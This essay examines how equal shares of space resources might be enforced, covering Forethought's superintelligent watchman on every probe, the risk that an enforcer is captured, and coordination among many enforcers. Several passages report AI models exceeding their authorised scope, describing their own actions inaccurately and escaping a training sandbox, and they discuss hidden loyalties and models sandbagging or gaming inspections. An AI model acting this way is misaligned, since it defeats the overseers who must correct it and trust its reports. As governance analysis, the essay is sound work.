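On Earth, a state can often wait until after a crime to act, because it can find the criminal within his lifetime. Nobody could respond that quickly to the conquest of a galaxy in Forethought's example. If the galaxy's neighbours were two million light-years away, a fleet they sent on hearing the news would arrive at least four million years after the conquest. An aggressor who discounted the future by only 0.001% a year would give a punishment four million years away about four billionths of a billionth of its full weight.

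Contracts have the same weakness. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agree that each will spend resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, having kept his side of the bargain the whole time. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to hear about it.

The argument is much weaker between neighbouring stars. A settlement four light-years away could learn of a seizure and send a response that arrived within about ten years, which is slow for policing but not for war. So threats might still protect shares inside a small region of one galaxy.

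Forethought also allows that space may favour defenders so strongly that star systems have little to fear from one another. That would help settled systems keep their equal shares, but it would also protect anyone who got to a star first and took it from its rightful owner. Forethought worries about several other things that defences wouldn't stop. Settlers could burn up resources racing one another to unclaimed stars. A civilisation might cause astronomical suffering within its own territory, or find a way to destroy everything within reach. One speculative example is false vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles in its path.

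### A watchman on every probe

Forethought, developing a suggestion in *AI 2040*, proposes requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent enforcer. People might delay the first launches until they had carefully chosen the enforcer's rules. They might even wait until technology had almost stopped advancing, because only then would they know which dangers it had to guard against.

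When the probe founds a colony, its watchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage there. It monitors industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligent systems, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. It needs to be stronger than everyone else in its own star system, but not the rest of the galaxy, and it arrives before anyone there has built an army.

The watchman then spreads by putting a copy of itself on every probe that leaves the colony. It also stops probes that break the rules against wasteful racing. It can't let even one probe leave without a copy, because that probe could found a colony with no watchman, and that colony's probes wouldn't carry one either.

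Inside the colony, the watchman stops anyone from seizing others' property, destroying the universe or causing astronomical suffering, all of which the universal code forbids. To do this it would probably have to audit how people use computing power and other resources. The colonists govern themselves in all other matters. *Applying three considerations of societal governance*, an earlier essay about nearer space, similarly gives "a global Leviathan" responsibility for security but not culture.

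Some of the watchmen's duties are optional. Two traders in different star systems could ask the watchmen to monitor and enforce their contract. This would solve Earl's problem, because the copy in Andromeda would see what Andy was doing. Forethought lists collecting taxes for public goods, such as scientific research, as a "maybe".

The watchmen would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote by everyone. They would also pass on warnings if somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Neither rules nor warnings could travel faster than light. A vote that included both the Milky Way and Andromeda would take at least two million years to count, so colonists would live for a very long time under the code that left with the first probes. Warnings would be delayed too, so if someone in Andromeda discovered a dangerous experiment and tried it at once, the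 watchman there would have to recognise the danger by itself.

Finally, the watchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system, and ideally once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But owners of shares in the same galaxy could still threaten one another, and after the switch-off they would have only their own strength and their neighbours' goodwill to protect them. Guaranteeing equal shares would therefore require either keeping a watchman on or finding an arrangement that works without one.

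### What each strength of guarantee would add

A protected starting share needs the narrowest mandate. Neyman's watchman stops invasions but leaves theft to national governments, so it would need an extra duty. Forethought's watchman already covers property. Neither can protect property until somebody has decided who owns what. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and he found no satisfying answer in the idea that people own what they work on. An equal allotment avoids this problem by assigning the owners in a register. The watchman can then enforce a simple rule that no ship may use a star without the consent of its registered owner.

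Equal starting shares would soon become unequal, however, because some people would sell theirs. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to the scenario because some people end up buying others' galaxies, which creates a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by today's standards. Some sales could also be unfair. A buyer with a very persuasive AI system might talk millions of people out of their galaxies for almost nothing without lying. A watchman that blocks only theft and fraud would then protect the buyer's ownership. To block unfair persuasion as well, it would have to judge what makes a deal fair, and a reader of Neyman's post points out that illegitimate influence is much harder to define than an invasion.

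To guarantee a minimum, the watchman would have to collect and pay out money. This widens the mandate, though perhaps not by much. Forethought notes that surveillance for tax purposes could be fairly lax, since it would not be a catastrophe if a few people avoided paying. The watchman would also have to count the claimants and decide whether someone's ninety copies count as ninety people. If the founders define the minimum as a fixed amount, such as enough energy for a comfortable life, every copy of the watchman can apply the rule locally. If they define it as a fraction of average wealth across all the settled galaxies, each copy needs to know how rich everyone else is, and its figures will be millions of years old.

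A mandate to maintain equality can't be narrow. In Nozick's best-known example, everyone starts with equal holdings, and a million people each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He ends the season $250,000 richer, and nobody has stolen or lied. To keep holdings equal, the state must either forbid the payments or take the money back, and it must do this again every time people trade or give presents. Nozick concludes that maintaining such a pattern requires "continuous interference with people's lives".

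Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* reply that much depends on how strict the pattern is. A rule that every public school must reach a certain standard interferes with people far less than a rule that all children must have equal opportunities. This is a fair defense of a guaranteed minimum, but not of maintained equality, which is about as strict as a pattern can get.

A superintelligent system could track what everyone owns, but it would have to follow every sale, gift and investment, whereas Forethought's watchman might need to inspect only large industrial facilities. Even perfect tracking would not keep shares equal between galaxies, because the system would learn of each fortune two million years late and need at least as long again to move anything. The closest rule that separate watchmen could enforce is a fixed cap on how much anyone may hold in one star system. Each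 watchman could apply the cap without news from elsewhere, but someone who held the maximum in a thousand systems would still be a thousand times richer than someone who held it in only one.

### What replaces war as the last resort

Countries that negotiate today know that either side can go to war if talks fail. The first commenter on Neyman's post argues that if war is banned, what happens instead when talks fail becomes extremely important. On Earth, countries could fall back on today's property rights, without war. Space has no similar fallback because nobody owns it yet.

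Each fallback favours somebody. If nobody may use space until everyone agrees, a country that is content with what it has on Earth can hold out for better terms. If the first to arrive keeps what it finds, the country with the best rockets has little reason to negotiate. If every person gets an equal share unless the parties agree otherwise, populous countries do best. The powers would understand this before they signed, so they might have to settle the hardest questions about space at the start, though Neyman had hoped to leave these to wiser people later.

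With the costs of war assumed in "The case that only a dominant enforcer would suffice", a bloc with an even chance of winning would refuse any share below 0.3 of the world's output if the value of a share rises in proportion to its size. If the value rises only with the square root of the share, the bloc would accept as little as 0.09. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so an equal share for every person would give the United States about 0.04, too little under either assumption. China, with about 17% of the world's people, would refuse under the first and accept under the second. Equal shares per person are therefore a much bigger concession from a strong country with a small population than an even split between two blocs would be.

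Neyman replies that the American states faced similar problems when they wrote their constitution. They disagreed about the slave trade and about whether large states should have more representatives than small ones, but they compromised because almost any union was better for them than none. Future negotiators would also have AI systems to help them find compromises. The arithmetic partly supports him. If war would cost each bloc five years of world output instead of two, a bloc with an even chance of winning would expect to gain nothing by fighting and would prefer any peaceful share, however small. A nuclear war could easily cost that much.

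Still, a country that would accept a poor deal as a last resort has reason to press for a better one. Neyman expects the final text to contain exceptions. He mentions one that would let China invade Taiwan, which he would regret but might accept to get China to sign. Another reader doubts that any major nation would give up the option of invading as a last resort. The likelier danger to equal shares is probably that the powers do agree to build an enforcer, but with an exception for each country strong enough to insist on one.

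### One design or many

Identical watchmen would all have the same flaws. Forethought warns that a single serious bug could endanger all of settled space at once, because the watchmen would hold overwhelming power in every colony. Builders could use many different designs that enforce the same rules, but more designs raise the chance that at least one is defective.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, flaws in different designs are independent, and each design guards the same number of star systems.

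| Designs in use | Chance that all watchmen are flawed | Chance that some are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | practically zero | 9.6% |
| 100 | practically zero | 63% |

The average share of star systems with a flawed watchman is 1% in every row. The rows differ in whether the failures come all together or one region at a time, so the best choice depends on how far the damage spreads. If one failure lets somebody trigger vacuum decay, the other watchmen can't protect anyone within reach, and a single design is safest. If a failure lets somebody seize the neighbouring stars, the loss may stay local, and using many designs would ensure that most people keep their shares.

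Forethought gives the same system the jobs of preventing the destruction of everything and protecting property. Neyman's idea of separate systems for separate threats suggests a possible solution, with one uniform design for the first job and a variety of designs for the second. The builders would then have to decide which system gives way when the two disagree. They would also gain less from variety than the table indicates, because engineers who share training methods and tools tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

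Even a very low failure rate would produce many failures at this scale. Forethought describes billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems, for a total of at least a thousand trillion systems. If each watchman had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing independently, about a thousand would fail. Forethought therefore asks for perfect reliability, which it admits nobody can achieve today. It hopes that backups, error correction and software mathematically proven correct will eventually make it possible.

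### Whether AI systems keep to a mandate

Forethought's researchers say they "would probably oppose" their own plan without strong guarantees that the watchman would enforce only the narrow code. They think people will probably learn to build provably secure systems with precisely specified duties. Several readers of Neyman's post are more doubtful. One says that training a model to behave well or badly in one area can change its behaviour in many others, so a watchman would probably have values beyond keeping the peace. Another says that attempts to build AI from clear rules have failed, and that the systems that work are very large statistical models whose behaviour is probabilistic.

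The evidence from 2026 is not encouraging. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Inaccurate reports would be a serious fault in an AI enforcer, because the governments that built it would rely partly on its own account of how it had used its powers.

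The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6.1 builds. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the institute gave models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they completed unauthorised attacks. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of tests.

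For a watchman, the details of these tests matter more than the percentages. In some tests the model attacked even though its instructions ruled out anything not on the list. Sometimes it concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that no rule explicitly forbade it. A narrow mandate forbids everything it doesn't permit, but a watchman that reasoned like GPT-6 Astra could decide that rearranging a colony's government was harmless, or that its specification didn't explicitly forbid it.

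These tests have limits as evidence. The attacks took place only in simulation, with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, and the institute said that some of the behaviour may have come from the model realising it was in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, and nobody built it to guard a treaty or proved anything about its code. OpenAI's testing also caught the problem with GPT-6.1 before release, and the company shelved the model. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could ever build a trustworthy enforcer. They are better evidence that developers can't yet do so reliably, and that making a model more capable doesn't automatically make it more obedient.

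The job itself may be part of the difficulty. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at finishing hard tasks and less likely to give up early. Jain said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A watchman would need unusual persistence and restraint. It couldn't give up easily against opponents looking for any way around it, yet it would have to stay within its mandate even when slightly exceeding it would prevent a seizure.

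Forethought's proposal allows more time to solve this than Neyman's does. Its watchman has to be ready only when the first probes leave for other stars, and Forethought is willing to delay them. Neyman's watchman has to be ready within a year or two, during a race, when developers have had the least chance to test it. Equal shares would need protection in the solar system long before anyone reached another galaxy, so they would need Neyman's version first, and its guarantees are weaker.

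People would also need to be able to correct a watchman that went wrong. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Neyman's watchman would resist being switched off except by the agreed procedure. If a fault made it ignore its limits, it might ignore that procedure too, and nobody would be strong enough to make it comply.

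A reader of the Forethought essay suggests increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what goes wrong, and repeating this several times before anyone leaves the solar system, rather than handing out galaxies immediately. Trials with real resources would also avoid the doubt about whether a model behaves differently in a simulation. But people could act on what they learned only while they could still replace the watchman, so the trials would have to start before it had overwhelming force.

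## The danger of an enforcer nobody can check

An enforcer strong enough to stop anyone from taking other people's shares is also strong enough to take them itself. Suppose eight billion people each own a galaxy, and a single system protects every claim against any coalition of claimants. Nobody owns more than anybody else, but whoever directs the system could reassign all the galaxies tomorrow, and the owners together could not prevent it. They would keep their galaxies only as long as the enforcer allowed it, just as they would depend on whoever was strongest if there were no enforcer.

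Power would be unequal even if the people in charge meant well. In a sketch of how a coalition of democracies might govern the first AGI project, Forethought recommends giving each country a fixed, weighted vote. If every person had a vote, a country could take control by growing its population, which artificial wombs or digital citizens might make easy. If every country had one vote, a person in any of about 100 small states would have at least 100 times as much influence as an American. Fixed weights avoid both problems at first, but they drift out of proportion as populations change. People with equal resource shares could then have very different influence over the enforcer.

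### A kind master

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to object to such an enforcer even if it never does any harm. Pettit argues that one person dominates another when he has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not he uses it. A slave with a kind master may be well fed and never whipped, but she is still unfree, because her good treatment depends on his mood and she has reason to flatter him and guess what he wants. By this standard, an unaccountable enforcer would dominate the owners of the galaxies even if it never interfered with their shares.

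Pettit doesn't object to all strong government, because laws that interfere with people need not dominate those who can control them through elections, courts and protest. A dominant enforcer can by definition defeat any coalition of the people it governs, so they could control it only if it obeyed their votes. If it obeys because it happens to want to, it is like the kind master. A machine that couldn't disobey would be more like a lock than a master, but its builders would have to prove that it had to obey.

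Some critics of Pettit think freedom depends on how likely interference is rather than whether it is possible, since any large enough crowd of neighbours *could* gang up on one person. On their view, people lose little freedom to an enforcer that is very unlikely to abuse them. But a small yearly chance of abuse becomes a large one over a long enough period, so their view supports such an enforcer less than it seems to.

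*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, applies a similar objection to AI systems that love humanity. If they decided how to distribute resources, the essay argues, they would be like parents who provide for their children and choose when to reward or punish them, which is close to a benevolent dictatorship. It credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances, since few presidents have been saints. It also notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, but people later judged that catching them didn't justify the loss of freedom. The essay concludes that no single entity should be in charge, but it doesn't explain what would stop a bloc that could already beat everyone else combined.

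Immanuel Kant had the same worry about a world government. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred separate states, even if they fought wars, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. An AI enforcer with a copy of itself in every colony could apply its laws as firmly at the edge of the galaxy as on Earth, so its despotism might last.

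### Who guards the guardians

Leonid Hurwicz's 2007 Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, examined whether any system of enforcement can avoid this problem. Hurwicz considered a rule successfully enforced when breaking it is less attractive than keeping it. Guards can make breaking the rule less attractive for everyone else, but the guards may be corrupt, and so may the guards who watch them. Since "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", enforcement looks impossible.

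Hurwicz thought real societies often escape this regress, for example by putting voters at the top. If the police are corrupt and their supervisors hold elected office, citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a reason to keep the police honest. Hurwicz assumes that voting is free and that losers leave office, but a dominant enforcer could ignore an election result. Voters may also choose badly. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64% of people approved of government by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project.

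Guards can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. This works if each guard can make the guard he watches behave. If guard 1 is stronger than the other two together, guard 2 may see him stealing but can't stop him, even with guard 3's help.

Officials sometimes police corruption out of ambition rather than virtue. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted them, partly because it helped their own careers. An enforcer at the very top has no superior who could promote or punish it.

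Some rules need no human guard. Hurwicz mentions parking lots with spikes that slash the tires of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The builders of an enforcer might try something similar, such as making it depend on fuel or spare parts that other people control, but if it is stronger than all of them, it can take these supplies.

This leaves what Hurwicz calls "intervenors", people with enough standing to discourage abuse and ethical standards that rule out abusing their own position. He thinks they are rare but exist, and gives honest judges as an example. A dominant enforcer would have to be an intervenor itself, because nobody else could fill the role. For an AI system, that means keeping to its mandate, which "A dominant AI with a narrow mandate" covers. If people direct the system, they must be good and stay good.

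### How someone could capture it

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that coups would become easier once AI could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots replace the soldiers, one person might be able to stage a coup without persuading anyone. That person would not have to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

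The simplest route is open loyalty to a leader. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. An enforcer of equal shares could have the same gap. Its founders might tell it to uphold a treaty and obey a council without saying what to do if the council orders something the treaty forbids.

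A hidden loyalty would be harder to guard against. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successor. Years later, a government chooses one of the descendants to enforce a treaty. Its inspectors examine the finished system, but the system has been preparing to pass their tests. If the company is far ahead of everyone else, the inspectors may also have to rely on weaker AI. The company's systems could even perform badly in tests on purpose to hide how capable they are.

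Deception this sophisticated is beyond current systems. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims until a chosen moment, but Forethought describes the deception in current systems as basic and easy to discover. It also says methods for detecting deception will improve along with concealment, so nobody knows yet whether they will keep up. Someone without inside access might instead hack the enforcer if they had much better cyber tools than its defenders.

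Someone who took power in an AI-enabled coup could be unusually hard to remove. A dictator today has to keep his generals and police chiefs content, and some of them may eventually turn on him. By contrast, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with loyal machines. He might also leave behind AI systems that pursue his goals far into the future.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think countermeasures could make the risk very low. They would have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, have militaries buy AI systems from several suppliers, and forbid any one person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Most of these measures work by preventing any single system or person from having overwhelming force, which a dominant enforcer needs. Founders could still split the authority to command the enforcer among many people. They also advise governments to centralise AI development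 only if that is necessary to reduce other risks, and to "coup-proof" the plans for any centralised project. Anyone who wants a dominant enforcer would therefore have to show both that equal shares require one and that its command structure would resist a takeover.

### What permanence costs

A guarantee for the distant future gives people a very long time to capture the enforcer. If the chance of capture is 0.1% a year, the chance that nobody captures it in 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

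| Chance of capture per year | None in 100 years | None in 1,000 years | None in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A 90% chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of failure of about one in ten million. The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real risk for any design.

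The table also uses a constant yearly risk, which may be too pessimistic. An enforcer might become harder to capture as its builders fixed its weaknesses and its lead over everyone else grew. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, there would be about an 82% chance that nobody ever captured it. Most of the danger would fall in the first few centuries, when people had the least experience with the enforcer.

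Capture also matters more when nobody can undo it. A weaker enforcer might be captured ten times as often, at 1% a year, but return to public control after ten years on average. In the long run, it would be in the wrong hands about 9% of the time. The stronger enforcer, with its steady risk of 0.1% a year, is safer for the first 95 years or so, but after 1,000 years there is a 63% chance that it has been permanently captured. A founder who cared mainly about the next few decades might therefore reasonably choose the enforcer that nobody can check, while one who wanted to protect shares for a thousand years would need it to be extraordinarily hard to capture.

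### A guarantor that cut its own guarantee

A guarantor can also legally break its promise without anyone capturing it. Alaska has paid its residents an equal dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund, whose principal nobody can spend without another amendment. The legislature first planned to pay people more the longer they had lived in Alaska, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated equal protection, so the first dividends were $1,000 for everyone. State law set later payments by a formula that took 21% of the fund's net income over five years and divided half of that among eligible residents.

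In May 2016, Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the sum to $695.65 million. An override needed the votes of three-quarters of the legislators, and they never voted on one. Each eligible Alaskan got $1,022, about half of what people had expected.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends automatically, without the governor being able to veto them. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. Writing for the court, Justice Winfree (2017) held in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* that the amendment did not exempt the fund's income from the constitution's ban on committing revenue in advance. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year,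 and the governor may veto it. The court declined to consider whether the dividend was good policy.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the cut "by far" his most difficult decision as governor but said it was necessary to secure future dividends. He may have been right, but residents had a claim only to whatever the state decided to pay, and the state itself judged how much it could afford. In 2026 the legislature was still choosing the amount. El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026) puts it at a $1,000 dividend plus $200 for energy costs. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since then.

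The payments did stay equal, partly because the state could not overrule the federal court that struck down its unequal plan in 1982. Alaskans could also take their governor to court and vote against him. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised larger dividends. These checks didn't bring the old formula back, but they kept the dispute within the law and left the decision open to reversal. A dominant enforcer in Alaska's place would face no higher court. The case is weak evidence about capture, because nobody seized anything, but it is better evidence that a guarantor who may lawfully cut a payment will do so when money is short.

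### Fixing the rule in place

Alaska could have put the dividend beyond any governor's reach, but the framers of its constitution were wary of such commitments. They considered dedicated revenues "a fiscal evil", a phrase Winfree quotes, largely because they take control of spending away from the legislature and the governor. If later governments can't break a promise, they also can't change it to correct a mistake.

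AGI could make commitments much firmer than a constitution, which courts can reinterpret and voters can amend. An AI enforcer could apply the original text for as long as the enforcer existed, even after everyone who understood the reasons for the text had died. This would be lock-in, where a rule or a holder of power becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Defenders of equal shares may welcome lock-in if the rule is right, but the founders would have to decide who counts as a claimant, and they might do so before anyone knew whether AI systems can suffer or deserve a share. If they decided wrongly, the enforcer would stop people who later recognised the mistake from correcting it.

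Forethought therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later.

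Expiry dates work better for satellites than for guarantees of equal shares. On Jefferson's schedule, a guarantee would come up for renewal 52 times in 1,000 years, and each time the strongest party could refuse or demand better terms. The founders could make the shares permanent and let only the enforcer expire, so that people regularly chose a new one. But somebody would have to remove the old enforcer, and a dominant one could refuse to leave as easily as it could ignore an election. A shutdown date in the enforcer's own code might work, unless someone captured the enforcer and removed the date first.

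### Whether secure power improves a ruler

This assumes that capture would be terrible. Some people who think about AI doubt that, and one of them argues at length that absolute power would make most rulers better.

The argument starts from the claim that most people have more goodwill than malice, and that circumstances determine which one shows. Past rulers lived in awful circumstances. A king who lost his throne might face torture and the murder of his children, so he had reasons to strike first. Ignorance caused much of the remaining harm. In the late 1950s, a Soviet regional chief in Ryazan promised to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he severely depleted the herds. Greed explains many other cases, such as the forced rubber trade in King Leopold II's Congo.

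A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. Nobody could threaten him, the AI would tell him the truth, and he could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, which someone who cared even slightly about other people would probably do. He could then think for centuries, listen to his critics, and ask the AI whether their objections had merit. On this view, distributing such AI widely is more dangerous, because anyone could use it to invent new weapons and the most vicious people might attack first. The defender of this argument estimates a 90–99% chance of good to very good outcomes under one powerful person, and a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible one.

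The opposing essay argues that how rulers treat people depends mostly on the gap in power between them. Leopold ruled the Belgians mildly during the same years that his rule over the Congolese was murderous. The critic argues that greed can't be the whole explanation, because the early United States had little use for Native Americans' labour and still treated them terribly. The United States did want their land, which a ruler with galaxies to spare would not need. But he wouldn't need these particular people either, and he could create others he liked better. He might also impose his religion on everyone or try to remake them. Rulers have usually wanted yes-men, and a flattering AI would let him lose touch with reality as much as he liked. The critic thinks ordinary people's defences would improve along with the weapons, so spreading AI widely would be safer.

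Other readers doubt that comfort improves anyone. A three-year-old who got everything he asked for would probably not grow into his best self. An adult could have the AI alter his mind in some strange way before he thought to ask for wisdom, and he might then never want it.

Neither side has much evidence. No ruler has ever held secure and unlimited power, so there are no direct cases to study. The percentages are one person's estimates, based on indirect psychological research and historical examples, including one about Russian serfdom that came from asking AI models. The author says the uncertainty is large. The critic gives no number and relies on a handful of rulers who all had rivals. Fear plausibly made many tyrants worse, but that doesn't show that safety would make them good. The defender also accepts that competition for power favours bad people and corrupts the rest, so whoever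 captured an enforcer would probably start out worse than average.

Even a 99% chance of a good outcome wouldn't mean a 99% chance of keeping equal shares, because the defender's good outcomes include worlds where the ruler keeps most resources for his own projects and makes everybody else richer than any past king with what remains. Those people would be well off but have no claim to what they received. The estimate also covers only one ruler. If a new one took over every 50 years, each with a 95% chance of being good, the chance of 20 good ones in a row would be about 36%. A ruler who never died would avoid that risk, but everything would depend on him.

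### What equal shares protect

Even an enforcer that worked perfectly and never fell into the wrong hands would protect cruel owners along with kind ones. If a treaty divided space between countries by population, a dictator could control his country's share for as long as the enforcer kept outsiders away. By one rough guess, up to 10^52 people might eventually live under such a ruler.

Today, outsiders sometimes end a tyranny. In 1978, Idi Amin's troops invaded Tanzania. The Tanzanian army drove them out, marched on Kampala and overthrew Amin the following year. A night watchman that prevented invasions would have stopped Amin's troops at the border, and Tanzania would not have gone on to overthrow him.

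Dividing space among individuals would avoid giving a dictator his subjects' shares, but it would create a very large number of small rulers. If one person in a thousand would enjoy tormenting others, such people would own eight million galaxies. That is still far better than one of them owning everything, but an owner could fill his galaxy with children or digital people who had no shares because the register closed before they existed. He would be their master in Pettit's sense, and the enforcer would keep rescuers out.

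The founders could ban cruelty as well as theft. Forethought's watchman would forbid astronomical suffering, but the mistreatment of a few thousand people might fall well below that threshold. If the founders lowered the threshold, the watchman would have to look into private homes and judge how parents raise their children, and anyone who captured it would gain those powers too. A narrower rule would let anyone leave an owner's territory and would set aside unclaimed stars for those who did. The watchman would then only need to find out who wanted to leave, although an owner could raise people so that they never asked to.

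## Enforcement shared among many actors

Shareholders might protect equal shares without a permanent ruler by combining against anyone who breaks the rule and dispersing afterwards. Superior force would exist only while someone was breaking the rule. In ordinary years nobody would command an army able to beat all the others, so a usurper would have none to capture. The arrangement depends on enough shareholders joining in when someone breaks the rule.

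### Why people fail to resist together

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Barry Weingast treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler who would fall if everyone resisted can survive if people resist one group at a time.

Suppose a ruler governs two groups that each have 8 units of resources a year, and he loses power only if both resist. He tries to take 3 units from each. A group that resists loses 1 unit, whether or not resistance works. If both resist, each keeps 7. If neither does, each keeps 5, and a group that resists alone keeps 4. Each group should therefore resist if it thinks the other has a better than one-in-three chance of joining, and otherwise give in. So the ruler could succeed in one society and fail in an identical one, depending only on whether the groups expect each other to resist.

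A clever ruler steals from one group at a time. The other group then has 8 if it does nothing and 7 if it helps the victims, and the ruler can also give it some of what he takes. Weingast says that asymmetries like this are hard to resolve without central coordination. The untouched group has a reason to help, because it may need help later. If it does nothing and the ruler then takes 3 from it every year, it loses the equivalent of 27 today at the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, compared with 1 for helping. But it has to believe that the ruler will eventually steal from it too. One of Weingast's cases is England, where the Tories largely tolerated royal attacks on the Whigs until James II attacked Tory interests too. He lost his throne in 1688, and Parliament then listed things that no king was allowed to do.

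A public list of limits on a ruler lets people recognise a breach at the same moment and expect others to react. The ruler then does best to obey the limits, which Weingast therefore calls self-enforcing. An equal-share rule suits this purpose fairly well because a large breach, such as a bloc with a tenth of the people taking half of the stars, would be hard to dispute. Under a rule that divided resources by bargaining power, members could honestly disagree about whether someone had taken too much.

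The signs of a breach should be equally clear-cut. "An uninspected data centre above an agreed size" is a better test than "preparing to dominate the others", because members who argue about evidence lose time to an opponent that may be growing very quickly. Members also need to face a penalty if they don't help with enforcement. Otherwise each will hope that the rest can manage alone.

### Boycotts and hired guards

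A group can punish cheats by refusing to cooperate with them, or it can appoint someone to punish them. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, 2020) compares the two. In its simplest model, each member of a group chooses every year how much to contribute. A member who contributes *x* loses *x* and gives every other member a benefit *f*(*x*), which rises more slowly as *x* grows.

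Without a guard, the strongest threat is that everyone stops contributing forever if anyone cheats. If each member has *k* partners and *d* is again the discount factor, this threat can sustain contributions up to the point where

*x* = *d* · *k* · *f*(*x*)

Now let one member become an enforcer, who contributes nothing but can spend effort *y* to hurt a cheat. If the enforcer fails to punish, everyone stops contributing. The most effort this can get out of the enforcer is

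*y* = *d* · *k* · *f*(*x*) / (1 − *d*)

The enforcer has to make an effort only once to keep all future benefits, whereas an ordinary member has to make one every year. With *d* = 0.9, the enforcer is therefore willing to put in ten times as much effort for the same benefits. If each unit of its effort does a fixed amount of harm, an enforcer sustains more cooperation than a boycott when that harm is above 0.1, or above 0.5 if *d* = 0.5. More generally, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that appointing an enforcer is worthwhile if the members are patient, the group is large or punishment is effective.

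They also find that when punishment is effective enough, the group does best if the enforcer punishes a cheat once and everyone then resumes cooperating. Adding a boycott would give people another reason not to cheat, but it would also reduce the future benefits that motivate the enforcer, so the enforcer would punish less. With weaker punishments, the best arrangement combines an enforcer with some withdrawal of cooperation, such as ostracism.

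Boycotts are also easy to trigger by mistake. If members and enforcers each make mistakes 1% of the time, a single mistake can start a collapse in a group without guards. In a group that relies on guards, a collapse starts only if a member makes a mistake and the enforcer then responds wrongly, which happens about one time in 10,000.

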